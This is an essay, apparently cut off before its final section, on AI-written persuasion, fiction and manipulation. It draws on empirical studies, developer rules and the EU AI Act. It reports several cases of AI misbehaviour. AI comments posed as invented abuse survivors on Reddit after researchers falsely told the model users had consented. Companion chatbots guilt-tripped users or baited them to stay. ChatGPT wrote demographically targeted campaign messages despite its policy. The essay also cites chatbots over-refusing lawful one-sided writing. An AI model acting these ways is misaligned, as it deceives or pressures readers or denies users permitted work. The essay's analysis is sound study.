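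A label saying that a text is fiction may not stop readers from relying on its errors. In experiments that Marsh and Lisa Fazio published in 2006, warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on them. Simplifying the stories, which should have left students more attention for checking, didn't help either. Having students press a key whenever they noticed an error helped, but only partly. People seem able to check fiction as they read, but they rarely do so unless something keeps reminding them.

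In the vaccination story, the assistant can invent the mother, her son and their quarrel, but it should check a doctor's statement about the risks of measles as carefully as it would in a leaflet. Characters can still be wrong. A novel about a family that distrusts vaccines would be lifeless if everyone in it quoted the correct figures, and a reader can usually tell that a frightened uncle is not an authority. A false claim is most likely to mislead readers when it comes from a character presented as trustworthy and nothing later casts doubt on it. The assistant can usually correct the claim or give it to a less reliable character without harming the plot.

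### Invented witnesses

Writers of testimonials don't have this freedom, because readers take the speaker to be real. Researchers at the University of Zurich relied on that assumption between November 2024 and March 2025, when they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some accounts claimed relevant experience. One posed as a man who had survived rape, another as a counsellor who worked with abuse victims, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked users for consent.

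The researchers' draft paper reported that 18% of the comments tailored to the recipient earned a delta, the forum's mark of a changed mind. The tailoring relied on another model's guesses about the person's age, sex, politics and other traits, based on earlier posts. Comments without tailoring earned a delta 17% of the time, and comments from a model trained to imitate successful ones on the forum earned one 9% of the time. The draft put the rate for human users at about 3%. When the forum's moderators complained, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the team later decided not to publish.

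The draft did not compare comments that invented a personal history with comments that simply argued, so the invented histories may have contributed little to these figures. Inventing them was wrong either way. A person who changes her mind because a survivor disagrees with her believes that someone who has been through the experience sees it differently, which would be a good reason to reconsider. In this case the survivor did not exist, and she had no way to find that out.

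A testimonial from an invented nurse would mislead voters even if every statement in it about hospitals were accurate, because they would believe that a real nurse saw these things and supports the measure because of them. Thirty such testimonials would also misrepresent how many nurses agree. A campaign that has accurate figures but no nurse can publish the figures under its own name.

The Zurich researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and that it need not worry about ethics. An assistant usually can't verify such a claim, but it can notice when a request depends on one. If the text would be acceptable only if its readers had agreed to be deceived, the assistant has good reason to ask how they agreed, or to offer a version without the deception.

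### True stories and missing facts

A text can mislead even if its witness is real and everything she says is true. One of Noggle's cases of manipulation is an advertiser who tells no outright lie but creates the impression that a certain car will make its owner young and sexy. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a subtler case, in which Anna is arguing with Bob in favour of abortion rights. She knows some true facts about how a fetus develops that would make Bob hesitate, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks he would be wrong to hesitate.

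Breakey calls it rational manipulation when someone argues for a conclusion she sincerely believes but hides a true fact because she fears it would lead her listener to the wrong conclusion, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect this. Anna's arguments may all be good, but Breakey objects that she has decided for Bob what he may take into account, when he would want to judge for himself. Breakey adds that Anna's method fails a "sunlight test", because it works only as long as Bob doesn't know about it. Mentioning the fact in the small print would not excuse her if she put it there so that Bob would miss it.

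Breakey allows several exceptions. Nobody has time to say everything, so Anna may focus on what she considers her strongest points, although this excuse weakens as the conversation goes on. She has no duty to search her memory for objections. People also expect one-sided arguments from lawyers, salespeople and politicians, and can look elsewhere for the other side.

That last exception covers a good deal of advocacy. Readers of a campaign leaflet know that it won't make the opponents' case, so an assistant needn't insist on including it. But Breakey warns that a persuader may think her role is obvious when her audience sees it differently. A voter who reads a nurse's testimonial may take her for an independent witness, when the campaign chose her from forty nurses because her story was the worst. Charity donors surely expect a favourable picture, but they may not expect the charity to leave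 out that the child's recovery was exceptional.

Stories make it easy to mislead by omission, because choosing one case means leaving out all the others. The writer may not even have to cut a sentence. If forty nurses gave interviews and thirty-nine described ordinary shifts, a truthful account of the fortieth nurse's shift would give readers a false idea of the hospital unless it also said how typical that shift was.

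### One patient in 200

Suppose a drug for preventing strokes causes a serious reaction in 1 in 200 patients. A user asks for a true account of Carol, who took the drug, collapsed in her kitchen and spent three weeks in hospital. The account is accurate, but a reader who has just been prescribed the drug comes away thinking the risk is 1 in 10.

She may be reasoning as she would about a neighbour. If the only person she knew on the drug had collapsed, that would be evidence about the risk, because the collapse would be a hundred times as likely if the reaction struck 1 patient in 200 as if it struck 1 in 20,000. But the writer went looking for someone like Carol. If 100,000 people take the drug, about 500 will have the reaction at the higher rate and about five at the lower. Even at the lower rate, the chance that at least one such patient exists is over 99%, so a determined writer could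 almost certainly find one. Carol's story shows that the reaction can happen and what it is like, but it is almost no evidence of how often it happens.

The mistake could change the reader's decision. Suppose that ten of every 200 patients like her would have a stroke without the drug and six would with it, and that she considers the reaction about as bad as a stroke.

| What she believes about the reaction | Reactions per 200 patients | Strokes prevented per 200 patients | What she has reason to do on that belief |
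|---|---|---|---|
| It strikes 1 in 10 | 20 | 4 | Refuse the drug |
| It strikes 1 in 50 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| It strikes 1 in 200 (correct) | 1 | 4 | Take the drug |

The writer can correct the error by adding one sentence: "About 1 in 200 people who take this drug have a reaction like Carol's." The addition fits easily into a one-page text and doesn't diminish what happened to Carol. An article that advises people whether to take the drug also needs to include how many strokes the drug prevents.

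A sentence giving the correct rate may not completely undo the impression the story leaves. In experiments published in 2011, Cornelia Betsch and colleagues showed people statistics about a vaccine's side effects and personal accounts from an online forum. The number of accounts reporting side effects influenced readers' sense of the risk more than the statistics did, and emotional accounts raised the perceived risk further. A writer who gives the correct rate but tells four stories like Carol's may still leave readers too frightened. Telling one such story with the rate beside it, rather than in a footnote, should work better, though Betsch and colleagues did not test placement.

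A rare case can still be the right one to tell. If Carol ignored a rash for two days before she collapsed, and patients who report the rash early recover quickly, her story could save someone's life. Some fear of the rash would be warranted even if only 1 in 200 patients had this reaction, because a reader with the rash can act on the warning. But her story would be a poor reason to tell all 200 patients to stop taking the drug.

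## Checking what readers know and how exposed they are

Telling readers how rarely patients have Carol's reaction corrects a mistake about the drug. Readers can also be mistaken about the story itself. They may not know that a rival company paid for it, that an AI assistant wrote it, or that it reached them because they had just collected a prescription.

### The test of openness

A writer can look for such mistakes by asking whether the text would still work if readers knew its purpose and method, and whether they would accept being influenced that way.

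The questions are most useful against covert campaigns, which can deceive readers without stating anything false. For example, a landlords' association might draft thirty letters against rent control and find thirty residents willing to sign them. Every figure may be right, and every resident may agree with the letter. But the letters impress newspaper readers because thirty people seem to have decided separately to write, and most of that effect would disappear if the association put its name on them. The Zurich researchers who posted on Reddit as invented survivors and counsellors relied on secrecy in the same way.

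Guilt trips are harder to catch, a problem the account of manipulation as hidden influence also had. The father who lists his sacrifices may get his visit even though his aim and method are plain. A novel also works without concealment, since readers weep over characters they know the author made up. But a detective story would be ruined if the author explained on page one how she planned to mislead her readers, even though they bought the book hoping to be misled.

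A text can be unfair even if it works openly, and some fair texts depend on readers not knowing something. If a draft would stop working once readers knew more, the writer has found something readers don't know, but still has to ask whether they would mind. That second question matters more, and it is harder because an assistant can only guess how readers would feel.

### Disclosing fiction and purpose

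Readers who are told that a story is fiction know not to take its events as fact. But the label may not change how absorbed they are or what they come to believe, as with Green and Brock's story about a murder at a mall.

Readers react more strongly when they learn that someone wants to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Participants then imagined that a campaign on the opposing side wanted to talk to them about it. Some read that the campaign aimed to inform them, others that it aimed to persuade them. They also read that they would talk to either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

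On seven-point scales, a persuasive aim raised people's sense of a threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK, and made the contact about half a point less acceptable. Using a chatbot reduced acceptability by a similar amount, but raised the sense of threat by only 0.19 points in the US and 0.27 in the UK. People also thought worse of an organisation that used a chatbot, but the chatbot did not detectably change their willingness to take part.

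These reactions are to a hypothetical conversation, so they can't show whether disclosure would make a real one less persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite older research in which warning people that a message was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. If that still holds, campaigns have a motive to pass advocacy off as information.

The results also complicate the test of openness, because people rated open persuasion as less acceptable than information, even though a campaign wrongs no one by announcing its aim. It is better to ask whether readers could fairly complain about the method than whether they would welcome it. A voter may not welcome a leaflet from the Yes campaign, but she can fairly complain if she later learns that the campaign was behind a nurse's apparently spontaneous letter.

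### Disclosing that AI wrote the text

Chu and Liu found that readers were less absorbed in stories they believed AI had written. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) had already reported this effect in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, using only stories written by people. They told some readers that an AI had written the story and others that a person had. Their first experiment, with 325 participants in Germany, used everyday scenes such as a couple oversleeping before a flight. The second, with 489 Americans, added science fiction.

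Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested the label on a much larger scale. In the 16 experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it or helped with it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the researchers tried humanising the AI and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

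In a newer and much smaller experiment, reported in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI label hardly changed ratings and did not reliably lower them, but it cut readers' typical estimate of the writing time from 148 minutes to 6.

The main evidence on policy arguments comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

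| Experiment | Text | Outcome | Difference when the label named AI rather than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messingschlager and Appel, Germany | Contemporary fiction | Absorption | 0.45 standard deviations lower |
| Messingschlager and Appel, US | Contemporary fiction | Absorption | 0.45 standard deviations lower |
| Messingschlager and Appel, US | Science fiction | Absorption | 0.17 standard deviations lower (could be chance) |
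| Michigan Ross, average of 16 experiments | Creative writing by ChatGPT | Ratings | 6.2% lower |
| Todasco and Cesare | Very short fiction | Ratings | 0.20 points out of 7 lower (could be chance) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy messages | Change in support | 1.04 points out of 100 lower (could be chance) |

The two sets of ratings may not conflict. A gap of 0.20 points is about 4% of the average rating under the human label, and Todasco and Cesare had too few readers to detect an effect that small.

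*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 92% of those who saw a label believed it, so the policy result isn't due to readers overlooking the label. The label could still have had an effect, since the margin of error allows a loss of up to 2.89 points. The published figures imply that individual changes in support had a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a loss of 2.89 points would be about 0.18 standard deviations, well below the 0.45 for absorption in contemporary fiction.

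Other results on argument are less consistent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which the same arguments were significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

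### Why labels affect stories more than arguments

Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy message without knowing who wrote it. A figure for how much money college sport brings in is equally relevant whether it comes from a professor or an AI. Authorship matters more for a story about a couple's last goodbye, because readers expect the writer to know something about such a moment. Messingschlager and Appel argue that people think AI lacks the experience that everyday fiction draws on, but find it a more plausible author for stories about robots. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that factual, logical messages are credible whatever their source, and expect readers to penalize AI authorship more when the appeal sounds more human.

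Studies of personal writing fit this explanation. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, showed 261 people in Japan several kinds of text, then told them how much of each had come from AI. Disclosure generally lowered trust in the supposed author, most of all in social and interpersonal writing, such as thank-you letters and a note to a friend in hospital. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), many readers said that learning AI had written the stories did not change how they felt about them. But some readers of human-written stories trusted the stories more once they learned that people had written them, in one case because the writers were parents.

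Nobody has yet put the same labels on stories and arguments and measured the same outcome for both. Absorption can fall without opinions changing much, so the contrast may come partly from researchers measuring different outcomes. Calling the model an expert may also have kept the label from weakening the policy messages.

If the explanation is right, an AI label would weaken the nurse's testimonial more than a leaflet of staffing figures. Many readers would think there was no nurse. Readers of a testimonial mostly need to know whether the witness is real and who recruited her, so a fuller note would serve them better. It would say that she works on the ward, that the campaign approached her, and that she used AI for the wording and checked the result.

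An AI label can't make up for a misleading text either. The policy messages persuaded readers about as well with the label as without it, so readers may well believe a false claim even when it is labeled.

### Age and grief

A text that is harmless to most readers can put strong pressure on a few, and age is a poor guide to who they are. Older participants in the policy experiment were warier of AI than younger ones and reacted more negatively to the AI label, with a penalty of about three points compared with the human label. But that wariness doesn't help them when AI-written text is unlabeled.

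A grieving reader's exposure depends more on timing. Suppose a hospice writes to a widow three weeks after her husband's death and invites her to give in his memory. The letter may be accurate, and her sorrow fits her loss, so someone checking its feelings and claims would find nothing wrong. She may still feel that by refusing to give, she is refusing him. The same letter would put much less pressure on her a year later. None of these experiments included bereaved people, so this is a judgement about a case, not a measured effect.

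### Stories made to fit one reader

An assistant can also tailor a story to one person's worries. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, did this with 31 people aged 61 to 82. Participants described a health habit they wanted to change and what got in the way. GPT-4o mini then chose a strategy suited to that obstacle and wrote a first-person story about someone with the same difficulty who made some progress. Each participant read two of these personalized stories and two that were the same for everyone.

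On a seven-point scale, participants rated the personalised stories 0.58 points more relevant and 0.40 points more relatable. Their ratings of empathy with the narrator did not reliably differ, perhaps because more than half of them were at the maximum. When they had to pick one story, 22 of the 31 participants said they felt most empathy with a personalised one. The study did not measure whether anyone changed a habit.

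The researchers presented all four stories as posts by older adults in online communities and did not disclose that they had used AI or personalisation. Only eight of the 29 people who discussed the stories afterwards explicitly identified the personalisation. One said it was "like someone was looking at my brain at my problems."

This use of the method is kind, but it does badly on the test of openness. In theory, such stories work because people gain confidence from seeing someone like themselves succeed. If nobody did succeed, that confidence rests on evidence that doesn't exist. Quan and colleagues themselves warn that a relatable narrator may lend authority to a strategy that doesn't suit the reader. An assistant could instead write, "Here is an invented example, based on what you told me." The reader would still get a practical idea that fits her problem, though it is unknown how much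 of its appeal the story would keep.

A text that feels more relevant isn't necessarily more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration in one experiment and schools in another, with more than 1,800 participants in each. Messages tailored to a person's traits and beliefs were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although the experiments could have detected a difference of two percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little gain from personalisation. These results should ease some fears about political microtargeting, but tailoring an argument to someone's beliefs is different from timing it for when they are least able to say no.

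### Companion apps

Repeated conversation is another kind of exposure. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and some people use them because they are lonely. Julian De Freitas and others found in earlier work that such chatbots relieve loneliness, but the companies behind many of these apps earn more when users stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond when users say goodbye. They held 200 short conversations on each app and ended every one with a farewell. They call these "real farewells" in the abstract, but GPT-4o played the user. Across five of the apps, the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies as emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and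 others implied that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none, so a companion can be built without these tactics.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The table shows what people did after three of the six possible replies.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages, on average | Further time, on average |
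|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The guilt-inducing plea kept people chatting longer, apparently by making them angry rather than guilty, since their reported anger accounted for the extra messages and their reported guilt did not. Many who kept writing were being polite, or repeating that they wanted to leave. The promise of one more thing worked through curiosity, but people did not enjoy the longer chat more. In a further experiment, this hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Both are far shorter than months with a companion, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt might matter more in a closer relationship.

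Openness would probably make the hook ineffective, since few people would wait for "one more thing" if they knew the app used the line to stop them leaving. It would do less against the plea. Participants already knew that Jessie was a program, and many still answered courteously. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Michal Luria says that nearly all chatbot users know they are talking to AI, and that knowing doesn't change how they respond. The plea is objectionable because it burdens a decision the user has already made.

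People's complaints don't reliably show which tactic works best. When 1,137 other adults read these exchanges, their intention to stop using the app was 70 out of 100 with the plea, compared with 46 with a neutral reply. They also rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it made them no more likely to want to quit. A company that watched only for angry customers would therefore drop the plea but not the hook.

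### Risks outside the text

Some risks are visible in a draft, such as a false deadline or a sentence that shames anyone who says no. Others depend on who receives the text and when. For example, a developer might ask an assistant for twenty affectionate lines for a chatbot character, including "You're leaving already?" That line is harmless in a play, but it puts pressure on a lonely person when software sends it every time she tries to log off. No one could tell from the wording alone that it would be used that way.

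The number of texts can matter as well. Thirty testimonials from nurses suggest a movement, and there may be one if thirty real nurses each asked an assistant for help. But if one consultant invented all the testimonials, each could still look just like an honest one, and an assistant that wrote them in separate conversations would have no way to connect them.

An assistant can still look for warning signs in the request itself. A letter template with a space for the donor's first name is ordinary, but if it has a space for the date of her husband's death, the assistant has reason to ask when the letter will go out. If a user wants the same opinion written in thirty voices, the assistant has reason to ask who the thirty people are. Without such signs, it can write a text that would be fair to most people likely to read it, and let the user decide who receives it. The company that runs the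 assistant is better placed to notice large-scale use, because it may be able to see that one account has asked for another nurse's story every ten minutes.

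## Finding what developers' rules and the law require

The companies that run assistants publish rules for their models and their customers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describe how a model should behave, while each company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers dangerous abilities in new models, including manipulation. In the European Union, the AI Act adds legal duties.

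On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The company's "red lines", its highest-level commitments, had not changed.

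### One-sided writing on request

Both companies let their models argue one side. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election, and says the model should write it. Models should take an objective point of view by default, but users can override this, and it doesn't apply to creative work.

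The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, cover sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay on request doesn't count as lying under them.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and users can't override this. A model should therefore refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though it can offer a persuasive letter for general readers. The rule applies even when someone asks to be persuaded. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to talk him out of voting for Candidate X. The model should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him, since anyone could otherwise pose as the target to get tailored propaganda.

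This rule fits the experimental evidence poorly, since studies by Argyle and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailored messages worked little better than the general messages it allows. There are still good reasons not to exploit a neighbour's insecurities, whether or not it works.

The rule's scope is also unclear. It prohibits manipulating a group, but in an example about young British adults the model declines to write anything "intended to influence a specific demographic group's political views", which would include writing that isn't manipulative. For example, a leaflet telling students accurately how a housing policy would affect their rents is meant to influence them without manipulating them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another revision of the Spec in August 2026, so the current wording may differ.

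The companies' rules for customers differ more than their rules for models. OpenAI says its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. The model may write the speech for Candidate X, but Candidate X's campaign would break OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT to produce it. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or use personal data to target voters. Under that policy, a campaign can use Claude to write an openly partisan speech.

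The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company runs experiments to see how close its models are to the threshold. The framework doesn't deal with individual requests, and a model far below the threshold could still write a dishonest charity letter.

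### Writing in another person's voice

When Claude writes "I have been a nurse for nineteen years", the "I" refers to someone else, so Anthropic's honesty rules don't determine whether Claude should write the sentence.

The constitution sets strict rules for how Claude itself influences people. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These rules closely resemble the tests of fitting emotion and openness. But when a user wants help influencing somebody else, Claude mainly has to weigh the potential harm against the benefits of helping.

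OpenAI's rules have a similar gap. Newsroom America summarises the new honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which concerns the model's own statements. The 2025 edition also bars models from steering users through psychological manipulation, concealed facts or selective emphasis. But that rule concerns a model pursuing its own agenda, and a fundraiser who wants a letter that leaves out the child's recovery is pursuing hers.

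The usage policies deal with false witnesses more directly. OpenAI's policy prohibits impersonation and deceit. Anthropic's prohibits political movements that misrepresent their source or scale, which fits the example of the thirty invented nurses well. But these policies bind the customer, who already knows that the nurses don't exist.

A model could ask whether the nurse is real, but OpenAI seems at first to discourage this. Under the rule on illicit behaviour in the 2025 edition, models should assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, and the model should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build one.

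Asking about the nurse is different because the answer affects the writing. An assistant can't describe a real nurse's ward accurately without details, so it can reasonably ask, "Which hospital does she work in, and what did she see?" A user writing about a real nurse can answer that without defending their own motives.

### Readers outside the conversation

Anthropic gives readers the clearest protection. In its constitution, it asks Claude to act as a highly ethical professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for. That standard covers a donor who receives a letter with an invented deadline, even though she never spoke to Claude.

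OpenAI's rules protect readers in more general terms. One of its red lines prohibits using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. According to Newsroom America, the new value of care also includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Neither provision specifies what a model should do when a user wants a slightly misleading letter for forty donors, since the mailing is small and not aimed at anyone's particular weakness.

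The Google DeepMind threshold concerns changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". People who talk to a chatbot for weeks fit this description. Someone who reads a letter that a model wrote has not interacted with the model, so the threshold probably does not cover her, even if many such letters are sent.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It binds both the suppliers and the users of a system, so it could apply to a campaign as well as a developer. A system breaks the main rule on manipulation only if it meets all of the following conditions.

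**Technique.** This condition is met only if the system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Inventing a witness is plausibly deceptive. A sad but true story is neither subliminal nor deceptive, and it is manipulative only if something else about it undermines the reader's autonomy.

The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so it counts even if nobody intended it. The law therefore avoids some of the trouble philosophers have with a model's intentions.

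The decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, **significant harm** to someone. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines discuss physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treat the harm's severity, scale and reversibility as relevant.

The harm condition excludes most of what an assistant writes. The companion Jessie's plea not to leave may well be manipulative, but losing less than a minute is not a significant harm. A chatbot that pretended to love a lonely pensioner until she handed over her savings would meet the condition.

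Votes are harder to classify. A voter who changes her mind because of an invented nurse's testimonial has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but it is difficult to say what significant harm she or anyone else has suffered. If the measure passes and a hospital closes, a court would still have to trace the closure to the testimonial.

Article 5 also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Grief is not listed, so the widow who gets the hospice's appeal would need to show that bereavement is a "social situation" and that her donation caused her significant harm.

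The Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Persuasion is lawful when it is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to weigh it and decide. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. Their test is still useful to a writer because it requires both accuracy and openness. It is stricter than Article 5, so a letter can fail it and still be legal.

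### When the law requires a label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, so a campaign's chatbot can't pass as a volunteer. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, though a hidden mark doesn't help someone reading a printed letter. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, and that date has now passed.

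The duty most relevant to advocacy requires whoever publishes AI-generated text to disclose that AI generated it, if the text's purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. People using AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt.

The exception for reviewed text is sensible for a newspaper that edits an AI draft, but it is easy to satisfy. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, and the writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues seldom edited the AI's text. A campaign manager who skims thirty testimonials and approves them all could argue that no label is needed.

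Separate EU rules, which have applied since October 2025, require political advertisements to carry a label naming their sponsor. Voters would learn more about such testimonials from that label than from an AI label.

### A campaign's short story

Suppose a campaign for rent control wants an 800-word story about a tenant whose landlord evicts her in January. The story is openly partisan, and the landlord has no redeeming features. The campaign will print it under its own name and label it fiction. The table compares this plan with two variations. In one, the campaign writes the story to appeal to renters in their twenties. In the other, it posts the story as a real tenant's account. The verdicts are inferences from the wording of the rules.

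| Rule | Labelled fiction for all voters | Labelled fiction aimed at renters in their twenties | Invented story presented as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 wording) | Allowed | Probably refused | Unclear for one story; prohibited at scale |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Prohibited as campaigning | Prohibited as campaigning | Prohibited as campaigning and deceit |
| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Left to judgement | Probably refused, as deceiving readers |
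| Anthropic's usage policy | Allowed | Prohibited if it relies on personal data about voters | Prohibited as deceptive |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Lawful | Lawful, unless it exploits a listed vulnerability and causes significant harm | Probably lawful, since significant harm is hard to show |
| AI Act, Article 50 | AI label probably unnecessary | AI label probably unnecessary | AI label required unless someone reviews the text and takes responsibility |

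Both companies' usage policies prohibit the invented tenant, the case on which the rules are most consistent. The AI Act is surprisingly weak here because it covers serious harm or undisclosed AI, while the story's main fault is that it is false. Other laws might apply, such as fraud law if the campaign used the story to raise money, or defamation law if it named a real landlord.

The rules differ most on the version for young renters, which is probably the one a campaign would most often want. Writing for an audience is ordinary good practice, and a tenants' union addressing its own members has to do it. A sensible reading of OpenAI's rule would let the story mention shared flats and first jobs, and reject a version meant to make young people panic about homelessness they are unlikely to face. But that reading depends on what "manipulate" means, which the rule doesn't define.

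None of the rules specifies how much anger an eviction deserves, how typical the story's landlord has to be, or how prominent the word "fiction" should be. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older neighbour example has the same weakness, since the letter is political, aimed at one man and designed to exploit his insecurities. A model could learn to refuse to write it without learning which of those features mattered.

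Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule about demographic groups makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, but it also blocks some innocent leaflets. Anthropic's approach can allow them, but a campaign can't be sure in advance what Claude will do.

### Too loose and too strict

Critics say that such rules do little to stop mass persuasion, and there is evidence for this. In August 2023 the Washington Post got ChatGPT to write a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump, although OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign material aimed at particular groups. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that it linked to a marketing firm in the Philippines, which had already used ChatGPT to mass-produce comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The Zurich researchers got around such rules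 simply by falsely claiming that users had consented.

Better wording would not have prevented all of this, because models don't always follow their rules. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on the October revision, that the Spec describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

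Other critics say that assistants refuse ordinary work. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama gave leading chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of them. Every chatbot declined to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sport, while most wrote one in favour. An assistant that helps only one side of a lawful debate influences that debate, even if each refusal looks cautious.

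Novelists and comedians have run into the same problem. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports on workshops with 20 professional comedians who used AI in their work. One said that a chatbot had refused to write a comic monologue from an Asian woman's perspective but had written one from a white man's. Some participants felt that the filters meant to prevent offence excluded the people they were supposed to protect.

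These studies tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so they don't show how often current assistants refuse. The developers now treat needless refusal as a fault. Anthropic's constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction among the familiar failures of over-caution, along with lecturing and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. OpenAI's 2025 Spec labels a bare "I can't help with that" a violation when the father asks for arguments against Candidate X. The 2026 edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. It suggests pointing out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but letting her decide. Similarly, an assistant could point out the passage in an overheated campaign story that goes beyond the facts, offer a fairer one, and let the user choose.

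Both complaints can be right. A refusal usually depends on the content of one request, such as a touchy subject or an unpleasant character. Mass persuasion depends more on how many texts someone orders and whether readers learn where they came from. If assistants became more reluctant to write partisan fiction, a novelist with one story in mind would lose much more than a consultant who wanted thirty fictional nurses. The consultant could run an open model on her own computers, where no company would see the pattern.

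## Applying the criteria to the three requests

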